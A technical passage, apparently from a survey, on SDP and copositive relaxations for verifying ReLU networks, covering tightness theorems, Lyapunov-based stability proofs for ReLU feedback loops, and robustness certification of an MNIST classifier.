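Σ ξₖqₖ = r and Σ qₖ² = r².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the first sum is at most (Σ ξₖ²)(Σ qₖ²) = r². The square equals r², so the inequality is tight, which requires qₖ = ξₖr for every k. Each vector therefore satisfies the network's equations by itself, up to the scale factor ξₖ.

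Each vector also satisfies complementarity. The matrix entry for ab is a sum of products aₖbₖ, none of which is negative, so if the sum is zero, every product is zero. Any vector with ξₖ = 0 must be zero because the input set is bounded. Dividing each of the other vectors by its ξₖ gives an actual run of the network on an allowed input. The matrix is therefore a weighted average of actual runs, so its objective value can't exceed that of the best run.

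The difficulty of verification now lies in the complete positivity constraint, which is convex but cannot be checked efficiently. Even testing whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard, as Zhang, Papalia and colleagues point out in *(DNN)²* (2026).

### The doubly non-negative relaxation

A completely positive matrix has no negative eigenvalues and no negative entries. Both properties are easy to impose in an SDP, and a matrix that has both is called doubly non-negative. If we require only these two properties, we get a relaxation that we can solve in polynomial time.

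Requiring the entries to be non-negative covers the cross-neuron products aᵢaⱼ, aᵢbⱼ and bᵢbⱼ for every pair of neurons. It also covers the products with the slack variables, so it implies the two inequalities that recovered the triangle. More generally, Brown and colleagues show that once the linear equations and their squares are present, multiplying two of the linear inequalities together gives a constraint that is already implied.

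Doubly non-negative and completely positive are equivalent for matrices with up to four rows, but not for larger ones. For example, five variables arranged in a ring give a matrix with 1 on the diagonal, (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618 in the entries for neighbours, and 0 everywhere else. Its smallest eigenvalue is zero and none of its entries are negative, so it is doubly non-negative.

Suppose the matrix were a sum of terms vvᵀ with non-negative vectors v. Its zeros would prevent any v from having positive entries at two variables that are not neighbours, so each v could be positive at no more than two variables, a neighbouring pair. Since p² + r² ≥ 2pr, the diagonal entries of the matrix would then add up to at least twice the sum of the entries for the five neighbouring pairs, which is 2 × 5 × 0.618 = 6.18, but they add up to only 5. So the matrix is not completely positive, and an SDP that checks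 only eigenvalues and signs can't rule it out.

Brown and colleagues describe a hierarchy of SDPs that exclude more and more of these matrices, starting with the doubly non-negative relaxation. They don't recommend using the higher levels as they stand, because the SDPs grow too quickly.

### What the constraints are worth in experiments

To find out which constraints in the doubly non-negative relaxation matter, Brown and colleagues generated 100 networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, drawing weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1. For each network, they used an exact mixed-integer solver to find the smallest output with both inputs between −1 and 0.1. They then removed one group of constraints at a time from the relaxation.

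| Group removed | Relative error of the bound |
|---|---|
| Non-negativity of the matrix entries | typically 243 to 51,000 |
| Squares of the network's equations | 63 to 40,000 |
| Linear input constraints | smallest effect, sometimes still exact |

A relative error of 1 means the error is as large as the true value, so the bounds in the first two rows are useless. The errors in those rows are larger than what existing methods lose, because those methods add other constraints, such as limits on each neuron's output. Brown and colleagues also compared such methods on the same networks. The relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues was never exact, while those of Fazlyab and colleagues and of Batten and colleagues sometimes were. The full doubly non-negative relaxation was often exact, and its median gap was orders of magnitude smaller than those of the other three.

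The second row depends on how the problem is written. Brown and colleagues list the squared equations as missing from Raghunathan's relaxation. They are missing if a and b have separate rows in the matrix and only a linear equation connects them to the previous layer. If we instead substitute the weighted sum for x, as in the previous section, each vector in the decomposition satisfies the linear equation automatically, so the squared equation holds too. The large errors therefore occur in the first formulation, not in every SDP that omits the squared equations.

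Four years later, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a faster way of solving the doubly non-negative relaxation. They write the large matrix as VVᵀ, where V has only two columns. This product can't have negative eigenvalues, and the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of neurons instead of its square. But the new problem isn't convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum whose value may not be a valid bound.

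So Zhang and colleagues add a second step, which looks for multipliers that prove the solution optimal for the full SDP. In earlier work on the plainer relaxation, these multipliers were unique under mild conditions and easy to compute. Here, many sets of multipliers fit the same solution because it has so many non-negative entries, several of which are zero at once, and the set the solver returns may not prove optimality. The second step searches these sets for one that makes the smallest eigenvalue of its matrix as large as possible. If that eigenvalue is not negative, the multipliers prove the solution optimal.

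On 100 networks of the same 2–10–1 shape, the two-column method found the exact answer in 95 per cent of cases. They also varied the width of a single hidden layer, and separately the number of hidden layers with four neurons each, with 100 random networks for every shape. The results were:

- The doubly non-negative relaxation itself was exact in all but two instances.
- The two-column method reached the relaxation's optimum in 84 to 100 per cent of instances, depending on the shape.
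- The bounds of Raghunathan's relaxation became looser as the networks grew wider or deeper.
- The optimality check never approved a wrong solution. In 0.075 per cent of cases it failed to confirm a correct one, because the solver ran out of time.

A test of speed alone used artificial networks with k inputs and k hidden layers of k neurons each, with every weight equal to 1 and a single allowed input. The standard SDP solver ran out of memory at k = 11 (121 hidden neurons). The two-column method's running time grew far more slowly. But finding the multipliers requires solving an SDP as large as the original, so the complete method doesn't yet scale as well.

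The doubly non-negative relaxation is nearly exact in these results, but the networks tested were small, with random weights and two inputs rather than trained weights and 784 pixels. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays exact on larger, trained networks.

### When theory guarantees an exact answer

A few theorems identify networks and questions for which an SDP has no gap. Their conditions are narrow. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, considers how far an input must move from a starting point x̂ before the output comes within a distance ρ of a target ẑ. For one neuron, the lifted exact form gives the right distance if and only if

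ρ ≥ |ẑ| or ρ < ẑ/(1 − min{0, x̂/ẑ}).

With x̂ = −1 and ẑ = 1, the relaxation is exact for ρ below ½ and for ρ at least 1. Between these values it is too pessimistic. For ρ = 0.75, the output must reach 0.25, so the input must move by 1.25, but the relaxation gives a lower bound of only about 1.146. The relaxation replaces numbers with vectors and projects the starting point onto a hyperbola. It is exact when the nearest point of the hyperbola lies on the hyperbola's main axis.

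For a hidden layer with weight matrix W, Zhang proves exactness in two situations. One is trivial: the starting output is already within ρ of the target, so no movement is necessary. The other requires every target output to be positive. If ẑ_min is the smallest of them and κ = ‖W‖²·‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖_∞, the conditions are

ρ < ẑ_min/(2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wx̂ − ẑ‖_∞ < ẑ_min²/(2ρκ).

If the rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1, then κ = 1. With ẑ_min = 1 and ρ = 0.1, each neuron's starting input can then differ from its target by any amount less than 5. In general, the target must be close enough to the starting input and the tolerance must be small.

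The usual question about a classifier is whether one class can overtake another. The problem here reduces to that question in the limit as ρ goes to infinity, where Zhang finds that the relaxation is often loose. With several hidden layers, the relaxation is usually also loose for finite ρ, except in the trivial case.

Zhang also uses a strict definition of exactness, which requires the SDP to have a unique optimal matrix of rank one. The relaxation for |x| in the previous section gives an exact bound but does not meet this definition, because x = 1 and x = −1 are both optimal.

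Azuma and colleagues study the largest output directly. Besides the one-neuron theorem, they cover a box of inputs with a diagonal weight matrix, where each neuron has its own input and the problem splits into one-neuron problems. They also state that the relaxation is exact for any single hidden layer when the inputs form a ball, wherever its centre lies. That can't be right as stated, because the interval from −5 to 1 is a one-dimensional ball, and we have seen that the relaxation allows an output of 1.125 there. Their proof takes certain coefficients as fixed although they depend on the solution.

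A stronger kind of certificate removes the problem with the midpoint. So far every multiplier on a constraint has been a number. In a sum-of-squares relaxation of order 2, the multiplier on an inequality may itself be a sum of squares of polynomials, and the one on an equation may be any polynomial, as long as no term has degree above 4. Such a certificate can derive products of constraints that an ordinary one has to be given. For a single neuron, for example, complementarity implies

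u·y(u − x) = y²(u − x) + y(u − y)².

Each term on the right is a square times a known non-negative quantity, so y(u − x) ≥ 0. The product y(u − x) is the one that corrected the bound on the interval from −5 to 1.

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, prove that a relaxation of this order is exact for certain networks with one hidden layer and a box of inputs. They first remove the neurons that are always active or always inactive. Then they connect two of the remaining neurons if these share an input. The theorem has three conditions:

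- Each neuron shares inputs with at most one other neuron.
- Two connected neurons depend on their shared inputs only through one common weighted sum. Whatever value this sum takes, each neuron's private inputs can still make its total input positive or negative.
- The property depends on a connected pair's inputs only through that common sum and each neuron's private sum.

For example, let p, q and s range from −1 to 1, and let two neurons receive 2p + s and 2q − s. They share only s, which contributes at most 1 in either direction, while each neuron's private input contributes up to 2, so the pair meets the second condition. Because different pairs share nothing, the certificate for the whole network is a sum of small certificates, each for one neuron or one pair.

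The neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) don't qualify, since they have no private inputs and x determines both signs. An ordinary fully connected layer with three or more unstable neurons doesn't qualify either, because all its neurons share the same inputs.

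## What can the exact form prove about a feedback loop?

The certificates in the last two sections covered networks that run once on a bounded set of inputs. In a feedback loop, a network's output affects its later inputs, and the usual goal is stability from every starting state, so we have no bounds on the signals in advance. The exact form is weaker here because the sign constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x drop out of the proof, and only products of them remain.

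### The loop and its Lyapunov function

Collect the states of the loop in a vector s, and the inputs and outputs of its n neurons in vectors x and y. The loop is

ṡ = As + By, x = Cs + Dy, y = ReLU(x),

where A, B, C and D are known matrices and the ReLU acts on each entry of x. The term Dy is called direct feedthrough. It lets some neurons read the outputs of others at the same moment, as the second layer of a controller reads the first. We assume that each state s determines x and y uniquely. There are no biases, so the loop can rest at s = 0. In the oscillator from earlier, s holds the position and velocity of the mass, the only neuron reads the velocity, and D = 0.

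A quadratic Lyapunov function has the form V(s) = sᵀPs, where P is a symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues. V is then positive everywhere except at rest. If it falls along every motion of the loop, the state goes to zero from every starting point. Its rate of change is

V̇ = 2sᵀP(As + By).

To apply the S-procedure, we write each constraint as an expression that is non-negative for a ReLU and add a weighted sum of these expressions to V̇. We then look for a matrix P and weights, called multipliers, that make the total negative for all s and y that are not both zero. P and the multipliers again enter linearly, so this is an SDP.

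### Why the sign constraints drop out

Suppose we include the sign constraints with non-negative multipliers ν and η, which adds 2νᵀ(y − x) + 2ηᵀy to the sum. For D = 0, the matrix of the whole expression has this last row, whatever the other constraints are:

| | s | y | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | −νᵀC | (ν + η)ᵀ | 0 |

The corner entry is zero because neither V̇ nor the sign constraints contain a constant. In the certificates for bounded inputs, this entry was 2γ − 2d, which allowed nonzero linear terms. As we saw there, a zero on the diagonal forces the rest of its row to be zero, so here ν + η = 0. Since neither ν nor η has negative entries, both are zero. With direct feedthrough, the linear terms must still cancel, so they contribute nothing.

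The same conclusion follows without matrices. Near the origin, linear terms outweigh quadratic ones, and a linear expression that is negative on one side is positive on the other.

The linear terms still drop out when we try to prove stability only for a region around rest. A constraint such as r² − |s|² ≥ 0 has a positive constant, so any positive multiplier on it would make the sum positive at s = 0. A local proof would gain little anyway, because doubling the starting state of such a loop doubles the whole motion. Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation*, use this scaling to prove that local and global stability are equivalent for these loops in continuous time. Richardson, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened stability analysis of discrete-time Lurie systems involving ReLU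 neural networks*, similarly prove that in discrete time, if the origin is the only resting point, it is either globally stable or unstable.

### The complete set of constant-free constraints

The remaining constraints have no constant term and take the form (x, y)ᵀM(x, y) ≥ 0, where M is a symmetric matrix with 2n rows. Vahedi Noori and colleagues worked out exactly which matrices M give a valid constraint for n ReLUs.

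Their idea is to fix the sign of every input. Let T be a diagonal matrix with 1 for each neuron whose input is non-negative and −1 for the others, and let u hold the sizes |xᵢ|. Then x = Tu and y = ½(I + T)u, since a neuron's output is either |xᵢ| or zero. Substituting these turns the constraint into

uᵀM_T u ≥ 0, where M_T = [T; ½(I + T)]ᵀ M [T; ½(I + T)],

and the semicolon means that one matrix sits on top of the other. The vector u can be any vector without negative entries, so the inequality holds for this sign pattern exactly when M_T is copositive. There are 2ⁿ sign patterns, so M is valid exactly when 2ⁿ matrices are copositive.

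Vahedi Noori and colleagues leave open how conservative a stability proof with this complete set is. For a quadratic V, it is not conservative, because the complete set fails only when no quadratic V works. To see why, suppose V decreases along every motion of the ReLU loop. For given x and y, take the largest value of V̇ over all states s that satisfy x = Cs + Dy. This value is a quadratic expression in x and y, and it is negative whenever y = ReLU(x), except at zero. Its negative is therefore a valid constant-free constraint, and adding it to V̇ gives at most zero. A small extra term makes the inequality strict, and another covers inputs x that the loop never produces.

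### The ReLU and the flipped ReLU

Changing the signs of both x and y leaves (x, y)ᵀM(x, y) unchanged, so the flipped ReLU also satisfies every constraint in the complete set. Vahedi Noori and colleagues use pairs of neurons to prove that no third function does.

In the variables aᵢ = yᵢ and bᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ, the complete set includes aᵢbᵢ = 0 for each neuron and, for each pair of different neurons,

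aᵢaⱼ ≥ 0, bᵢbⱼ ≥ 0 and aᵢbⱼ ≥ 0.

So no two of these numbers can have opposite signs. If none is negative, every neuron satisfies the exact form and y is the ReLU of x. If none is positive, y is the flipped ReLU of x.

This argument applies to one input vector at a time, so a function could use the ReLU for some input vectors and the flipped ReLU for others and still satisfy every constraint. Vahedi Noori and colleagues exclude such functions by treating each output as a function of its own input only. Continuity also excludes them when there are at least two neurons, because the ReLU and the flipped ReLU agree only at x = 0, and removing one point doesn't divide a plane or a higher-dimensional space into separate parts.

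Removing one point does divide a line, and so the result fails for a single neuron. We can check this by hand. For n = 1, the two sign patterns give the conditions

M₁₁ ≥ 0 and M₁₁ + 2M₁₂ + M₂₂ ≥ 0.

The zero map produces the pairs (x, 0), where the quadratic expression equals M₁₁x². The identity produces the pairs (x, x), where it equals (M₁₁ + 2M₁₂ + M₂₂)x². Both expressions are non-negative for every x, so the linear gains 0 and 1 satisfy every constant-free constraint that the ReLU satisfies.

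### Why the oscillator has no quadratic certificate

The oscillator is unstable with gain 1, which every constant-free constraint on a single ReLU admits, so no proof from such constraints exists.

Better constraints would not help, because the limitation comes from using a quadratic V. Suppose V falls along all motions of a one-neuron loop with D = 0. When x is positive, the ReLU passes it through, so V̇ = 2sᵀP(A + BC)s. This expression has the same value at s and −s, so if it is negative for every state with x > 0, it is also negative for every state with x < 0. V therefore proves that the loop with gain 1 is stable. The same argument, starting from negative x, shows that V also proves stability for gain 0.

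V̇ is also linear in the gain, so a V that falls for gains 0 and 1 falls for every gain between them, even one that varies in time. So for one neuron without direct feedthrough, the exact form with a quadratic V proves stability for the same loops as the sector condition. Li and colleagues found the same for saturation (see the first section).

The flipped ReLU theorem needs two neurons, but adding a dummy neuron to the oscillator that takes −ṗ as input and affects nothing doesn't rule out a constant gain of 1 for the first neuron. The pair constraints prevent both neurons from having gain 1 at the same time, but they allow the ReLU at one moment and the flipped ReLU at the next. Switching between the two whenever ṗ changes sign keeps the first neuron's gain at 1.

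### What a second neuron makes possible

Pairs of neurons help when the neurons do real work together. Consider again the runaway machine ṡ = s + u, which the sector condition could not prove stable. Its controller is u = −2(y₁ − y₂), where y₁ = ReLU(s) and y₂ = ReLU(−s). With V = s² we have

V̇ = 2s(s − 2y₁ + 2y₂),

and the right-hand side equals

−s² − (2y₁ − 2y₂ − s)² − 4y₁y₂ − 4(y₁ − s)(y₂ + s) + 4y₁(y₁ − s) + 4y₂(y₂ + s).

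The last two terms are zero by complementarity. The products y₁y₂ and (y₁ − s)(y₂ + s) are non-negative because the sign constraints on the two neurons make each factor non-negative. So V̇ ≤ −s², and the machine is stable.

Each product excludes one false behaviour. If both neurons had gain 1, y₁y₂ would be −s², and if both had gain 0, (y₁ − s)(y₂ + s) would be −s². The proof does not need the complementarity equation, because the sector condition already makes the last two terms at most zero. The proof uses the sign constraints only through their products.

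### Copositive multipliers

Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers*, bring all such products into a stability proof at once. Their starting point is the problem above, that the sign constraints are linear while the method needs quadratic expressions. They collect y − x and y in one vector with 2n entries, none of which is negative for a ReLU. For any copositive matrix Q, this gives the constraint

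(y − x, y)ᵀ Q (y − x, y) ≥ 0.

Testing whether a matrix is copositive is hard in general, so Q is restricted to sums S + N, where S has no negative eigenvalues and N has no negative entries. Every copositive matrix with up to four rows can be written this way, which is enough for two neurons, but some larger ones cannot.

S can be dropped from a stability proof because it only adds a non-negative quantity to an expression that has to be negative. This leaves N, whose entries are non-negative multipliers on products such as yᵢyⱼ and yᵢ(yⱼ − xⱼ). Nishinaka and colleagues use exactly this smaller family, together with a multiplier of either sign on each complementarity equation.

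Ebihara and colleagues tested their constraints on a recurrent network with six ReLUs, two of whose weights they varied over a grid. A recurrent network is one whose outputs feed back into it at the next step. They compared four tests:

- a small-gain test, which asks only whether the loop shrinks signals
- the same test with the added knowledge that ReLU outputs are non-negative
- a test that combines the best existing sector and slope constraints
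- that combination plus the copositive constraints

The fourth test necessarily proved stability for every pair of weights that the third did, and it also did so for many more. The second test was generally much weaker than the third, but it succeeded where the third failed when the two weight parameters were 1.0 and 1.4. Knowing that outputs are non-negative therefore adds information that the sector and slope constraints together do not contain.

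Vahedi Noori and colleagues compared such products with their complete set on a loop with four ReLUs, whose effect they scaled by a factor α. They could prove stability for α up to 0.699 with the products and a relaxed Q, and up to about 1.10 with the complete set. They take this as a sign that the complete set contains constraints that no copositive Q provides.

The two families are in fact the same if we test copositivity exactly. By complementarity, the entry of Q that multiplies aᵢbᵢ is free. Let q and r be the diagonal entries for aᵢ and bᵢ, and set the free entry to √(qr). The terms in aᵢ and bᵢ alone then form the square (√q·aᵢ + √r·bᵢ)². If we trade aᵢ against bᵢ so that this square stays constant, everything else changes linearly, so the expression is smallest when aᵢ or bᵢ is zero. A validity condition for one of the sign patterns already covers that case. Repeating the step for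 every neuron turns any matrix M from the complete set into a single copositive Q. (If q or r is zero, the argument needs a small change.)

So the difference between 0.699 and 1.10 comes from the relaxation. With four ReLUs, the complete set requires 16 matrices with four rows each, and the form S + N covers every copositive matrix of that size. The single matrix Q has eight rows, and S + N misses some copositive matrices that large. The number of matrices in the complete set doubles with each additional neuron, so Khalife and colleagues apply it only to small blocks of neurons.

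### The circle-like criterion

Richardson and colleagues had earlier derived a smaller test, which strengthens the circle criterion. In its modern form, the circle criterion combines a quadratic V with the sector condition for each neuron. Richardson and colleagues add two kinds of products. Let Λ be a matrix whose diagonal entries may have either sign and whose other entries are at most zero. Then

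yᵀΛ(x − y) ≥ 0.

The diagonal terms are zero by complementarity. Every other term is non-negative, because it is the product of a non-positive number and yᵢ(xⱼ − yⱼ), which is also non-positive. For any matrix Q without negative entries, yᵀQy ≥ 0 also holds, because no output is negative.

Now add twice each expression to V̇ and substitute x = Cs + Dy. The loop is stable if the matrix

| | s | y |
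|---|---|---|
| **s** | AᵀP + PA | PB + CᵀΛᵀ |
| **y** | BᵀP + ΛC | Q + Qᵀ − Λ(I − D) − (I − D)ᵀΛᵀ |

has only negative eigenvalues. Richardson and colleagues call this the circle-like criterion. Setting Q = 0 and restricting Λ to a diagonal matrix with positive entries gives back the ordinary circle criterion, so the new test is never weaker.

For one neuron with D = 0, the exact form is no stronger than the sector condition. The bottom-right entry is then 2(Q − Λ), which must be negative, so Λ is larger than Q and therefore positive. Replacing Q by zero only makes the entry more negative. This leaves a positive multiplier on the sector condition, which is the circle criterion.

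The circle-like criterion omits the products (yᵢ − xᵢ)(yⱼ − xⱼ), although Richardson and colleagues list them among the available constraints. All the terms it uses vanish when y = 0, so it can succeed only if the loop is stable with every neuron switched off. It therefore cannot certify the runaway machine, whose stability proof needs the omitted product.

### The Popov-like criterion and the published comparison

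Richardson and colleagues also change the Lyapunov function. The Popov criterion, a classical refinement of the circle criterion, adds the area under each neuron's graph from 0 to xᵢ. For a ReLU this area is yᵢ²/2, so the new function is

V = sᵀPs + Σ ρᵢyᵢ², with ρᵢ > 0.

If D = 0, the rate of change of yᵢ² is 2yᵢẋᵢ, which is also quadratic in s and y, so the rest of the derivation still applies. The paper first allows a more general V, in which the added ReLUs read arbitrary combinations of the neurons' inputs. The resulting condition is no longer linear in its unknowns, so the paper proposes two simplified versions that an SDP solver can handle. The formula above belongs to the simpler version.

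This V can take different values at s and −s, but it still can't prove the oscillator stable. Where x > 0, V equals the quadratic sᵀPs + ρx², which would have to fall while the neuron has gain 1. As before, this quadratic would then fall on the other side too and prove the loop with gain 1 stable.

For several neurons, the improvement can be large. The comparison by Richardson and colleagues, mentioned earlier for a positive system, covers eight loops from the literature. The table gives the largest scaling α of the ReLU at which each criterion proves stability. The last column gives the better result from two existing tests that use the ReLU's limited slope, one by Park and one based on Zames–Falb multipliers, which link a neuron's signals at different times.

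| Example | States | ReLUs | Circle | Circle-like | Popov | Popov-like | Best slope test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 20.88 | 39.52 | 434.3 | 9,990 | 448.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 89.9025 | 89.9025 | 89.9025 | 89.9106 | 89.9025 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.5236 | 0.6818 | 0.5236 | 0.6818 | 0.5526 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 0.0813 | 0.0814 | 0.0824 | 0.0830 | 0.0845 |
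| 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.1946 | 0.3901 | 0.1947 | 0.5048 | 0.2785 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | 0.0966 | 0.1232 | 0.0968 | 0.1462 | 0.1040 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 2.0221 | 2.0221 | 2.0221 | 2.0221 | 2.0221 |

In example 6, the products double the range that the circle criterion covers, and the richer V extends it to about 2.6 times the original. Example 8 is the positive system from earlier, where all the criteria give the same result. In example 1, the choice of V matters more than the choice of constraints, since the ordinary Popov criterion reaches 434, while the circle-like criterion reaches only 39.5. In example 5, the slope tests do slightly better than every criterion tailored to the ReLU.

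The other simplified version of the Popov-like criterion reached 52,430 in example 1, but it did worse than the ordinary Popov criterion in examples 2 and 5. None of the loops has more than five ReLUs, which Richardson and colleagues acknowledge is small for a neural network.

### Using several moments at once

In a discrete-time loop with one neuron, we can pair the neuron's outputs at different time steps instead of pairing different neurons. Over N successive steps, the neuron gives N input–output pairs on the ReLU graph, and the product of any two of its outputs is non-negative, as it is for two different neurons. Lifting treats these N steps as one long step of a loop with N neurons.

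The discrete loop from earlier, s(n+1) = −3s(n) + 2.8·ReLU(s(n)), shows how this works. It is unstable with gain 0, so neither the sector condition nor any constant-free constraint on a single step can prove it stable. Now take two steps, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, with outputs y₀ and y₁, and let

e = y₁ − 3(y₀ − s₀).

Expanding e² and using complementarity at both steps gives

e² = −0.2y₀y₁ − 3(y₀ − s₀)(y₁ − s₁).

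Neither product is negative, so e = 0. The equations of the loop also give s₂ = 0.6s₀ + 2.8e, so two steps multiply the state by 0.6. In the form that a solver would use, with V = s²,

s₀² − s₂² = (0.8s₀ − 2.1e)² − 12.25e².

The multiplier 12.25 is enough to show that V does not rise over two steps, and any larger one shows that it falls.

In *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, Vahedi Noori and colleagues apply lifting to a standard test loop with one neuron and two states. Written out, it is

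x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 2αy(k) − 0.92αy(k−1), with y = ReLU(x).

With gain 1 in place of the ReLU, the loop becomes unstable at α ≈ 1.087, so no proof that covers every function with slopes from 0 to 1 can establish stability beyond that value.

We can find the true limit on α for the ReLU loop by hand. If x(k) is zero or negative, then y(k) = 0, and x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 0.92αy(k−1) is not positive either. All later values of x are then zero or negative too, and from x(k+1) onward x halves at each step. If x stays positive instead, it falls by at least half at each step. The ReLU loop is therefore stable for every α ≥ 0, so a perfect method would give no upper limit on α.

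Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, return to this loop with a different way of using several moments. An integral quadratic constraint need not hold at each moment, only when we add it up over time. Theirs multiply a neuron's current signals by its signals up to N steps earlier, and V may depend on these stored signals as well as on the state. Here are the largest values of α from both papers:

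| N | ReLU, lifting | Slope only, lifting | ReLU, stored signals | Slope only, stored signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6516 | 0.6516 | 0.6504 | 0.6500 |
| 2 | 0.6516 | 0.6516 | 1.4553 | 0.9094 |
| 3 | 1.1734 | 0.8072 | 169.68 | 0.9109 |
| 4 | 2.2156 | 0.8484 | 221.19 | 0.9109 |
| 5 | 4.2999 | 0.8636 | | |
| 8 | 33.472 | 0.8820 | | |
| 12 | 181.54 | 0.8911 | | |

The small differences at N = 1 are within the tolerance of the search. With lifting, N = 1 means a single step, and the exact form and the slope constraints give the same value, as they must by the argument about quadratic V. From N = 3 on, lifting with the ReLU constraints gives values above 1.087, so these proofs no longer cover a linear gain of 1. With stored signals, the same happens at N = 2. The values in the slope-only columns stay below 1.087, although Vahedi Noori and colleagues cite an earlier search over Zames–Falb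 multipliers that reached it.

The new constraints for stored signals include all Zames–Falb multipliers of the same length, so the ReLU result can't be worse than the one those multipliers give. The 2025 paper covers a single ReLU. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to any number of ReLUs. It proves that the method's bounds never get worse as N grows, and reports tighter bounds than existing methods give on a small recurrent network.

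The ReLU's scaling property, listed earlier, adds nothing to these methods. It lets us rescale each neuron in a valid constraint by a positive number and get another valid constraint. But scaling neuron i by dᵢ and neuron j by dⱼ only changes the multiplier on yᵢyⱼ by a factor of dᵢdⱼ. The new multiplier is still non-negative, so the solver would already have been able to use it. The 2024 paper shows that rescaling can help if we use only slope constraints, whose multipliers must satisfy conditions that rescaling may break.

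### Bounding the effect of disturbances

The same certificates can also bound how strongly a stable loop reacts to disturbances. We measure a signal's size by the square root of its sum of squares over all time. The loop's gain is the largest ratio of output size to disturbance size when the loop starts from rest. To bound the gain by γ, we add |output|² − γ²|disturbance|² to the change in V and require the total to be negative. Summing over time then gives the bound, because V starts at zero and never becomes negative.

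Vahedi Noori and colleagues computed such bounds for a recurrent network with four states and two ReLUs, again with lifting over N steps:

| N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU constraints | 7.556 | 5.530 | 3.932 | 3.466 | 3.247 | 3.128 |
| Slope constraints only | 34.379 | 13.450 | 7.992 | 5.844 | 4.811 | 4.263 |

The ReLU constraints lower the bound by a factor of about 4.5 at N = 1 and about 1.4 at N = 6. The bounds in both rows are still falling at N = 6, so the true gain may be lower than 3.128. In this example the ReLU constraints mostly reduce the number of steps needed, since they give a better bound with three steps than the slope constraints give with six. But in the one-neuron loop, the slope constraints could not go beyond 1.087 with any number of steps.

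### When the search for a proof fails

A failed search for P and the multipliers usually doesn't settle whether the loop is stable, but sometimes the solver can prove that it is unstable. Nishinaka and colleagues study the dual of their stability condition, which has a solution exactly when that search fails. The unknown in the dual is a matrix H that represents the products of the entries of (s, y), as in the lifted relaxation for bounded inputs.

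If H has rank one, it contains an actual state h and the matching ReLU outputs y, and these satisfy

Ah + By = λh for some λ ≥ 0.

A loop that starts at h then moves along a straight line, s(t) = e^(λt)·h, and never settles. In one example with two states and five ReLUs, the solver found h = (−0.628, −0.778) and λ ≈ 0.104. The same loop converges to zero when it starts at (1, 1), so a few simulations could easily have failed to reveal the instability.

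If H has a higher rank, a hierarchy of larger SDPs may help. The order-N problem adds variables for λh, λ²h, …, λ^(N−1)h, with equations that tie each to the one before. In another example with two states and five ReLUs, the first two orders gave no rank-one solution, but the third gave one with λ ≈ 0.486. Nishinaka and colleagues have not proved that the hierarchy always finds such a motion when one exists.

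The method can only detect growth along a straight line. Raising the oscillator's controller strength to 0.9 makes the loop unstable, but its state swings back and forth as it grows, so no rank-one solution exists at any order. At the original strength of 0.6, the oscillator is stable and no rank-one solution can exist either. The stability condition fails in both cases because there is no quadratic V, so the two tests give the same results for the stable and unstable oscillators.

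## What does each description gain and cost in practice?

Maleki and Adibi measured how much weaker a certificate for a trained image classifier becomes when the SDP keeps fewer constraints. Their network has one hidden layer of 500 ReLUs and classifies 28 × 28 MNIST images of handwritten digits. An image counts as certified if the SDP rules out all nine wrong digits for changes of up to ε in every pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

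The full version is the lifted relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, which uses the exact form for every neuron. The other two versions leave out some of its constraints. The last column gives the share of images for which a standard attack found a change that fools the network, so those images cannot be certified. The times are averages per image.

| ε | Full SDP | Reduced | Smallest | Attack succeeds |
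|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 88% (329 min) | 88% (152 min) | 42% (104 min) | 10% |
| 0.15 | 84% (318 min) | 84% (144 min) | 0% (26 min) | 16% |
| 0.20 | 66% (296 min) | 66% (121 min) | 0% (18 min) | 28% |
| 0.25 | 22% (156 min) | 22% (66 min) | 0% (18 min) | 58% |

At ε = 0.15 the full SDP certifies every image on which the attack failed, so no verifier could certify more. The reduced version does equally well in less than half the time, and on a typical image its bounds differ from the full ones by about 0.0001. The smallest version certifies nothing. Its 26-minute run time understates how long a complete check would take, because the program stops checking an image as soon as it cannot rule out one wrong digit.

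### Which constraints do the work?

The text does not make clear which constraints these versions contain. According to the text, the reduced version keeps y ≥ 0 but drops y ≥ x and "the quadratic constraint", and the smallest version also drops y ≥ 0. But the full SDP has two kinds of quadratic constraint, the complementarity equations and the limits on the pixels. Without the equations, the neurons' outputs have no upper limit, and without the pixel limits, the inputs are unbounded. Dropping either kind would normally make the bound on the margin infinite, not within 0.0001 of the full SDP's bound.

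Dropping y ≥ x also allows every hidden neuron to output zero whatever its input, because zero satisfies y ≥ 0, the complementarity equation and the sector condition. The score of each class is then its output bias, the constant added in the last step. A certificate must cover this case, so it can succeed only for images of the class with the largest output bias. That class is one of the ten digits in MNIST, but the reduced version certified 88 per cent of the images. It must therefore have contained y ≥ x or something with the same effect. Bounds on each neuron's input could have that effect by fixing the neurons that are always active, but the SDP as printed has no such bounds.

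By the same argument, without the constraint y ≥ 0 the SDP must also cover the network with every ReLU replaced by y = x, so it can certify only images that this linear classifier classifies correctly.

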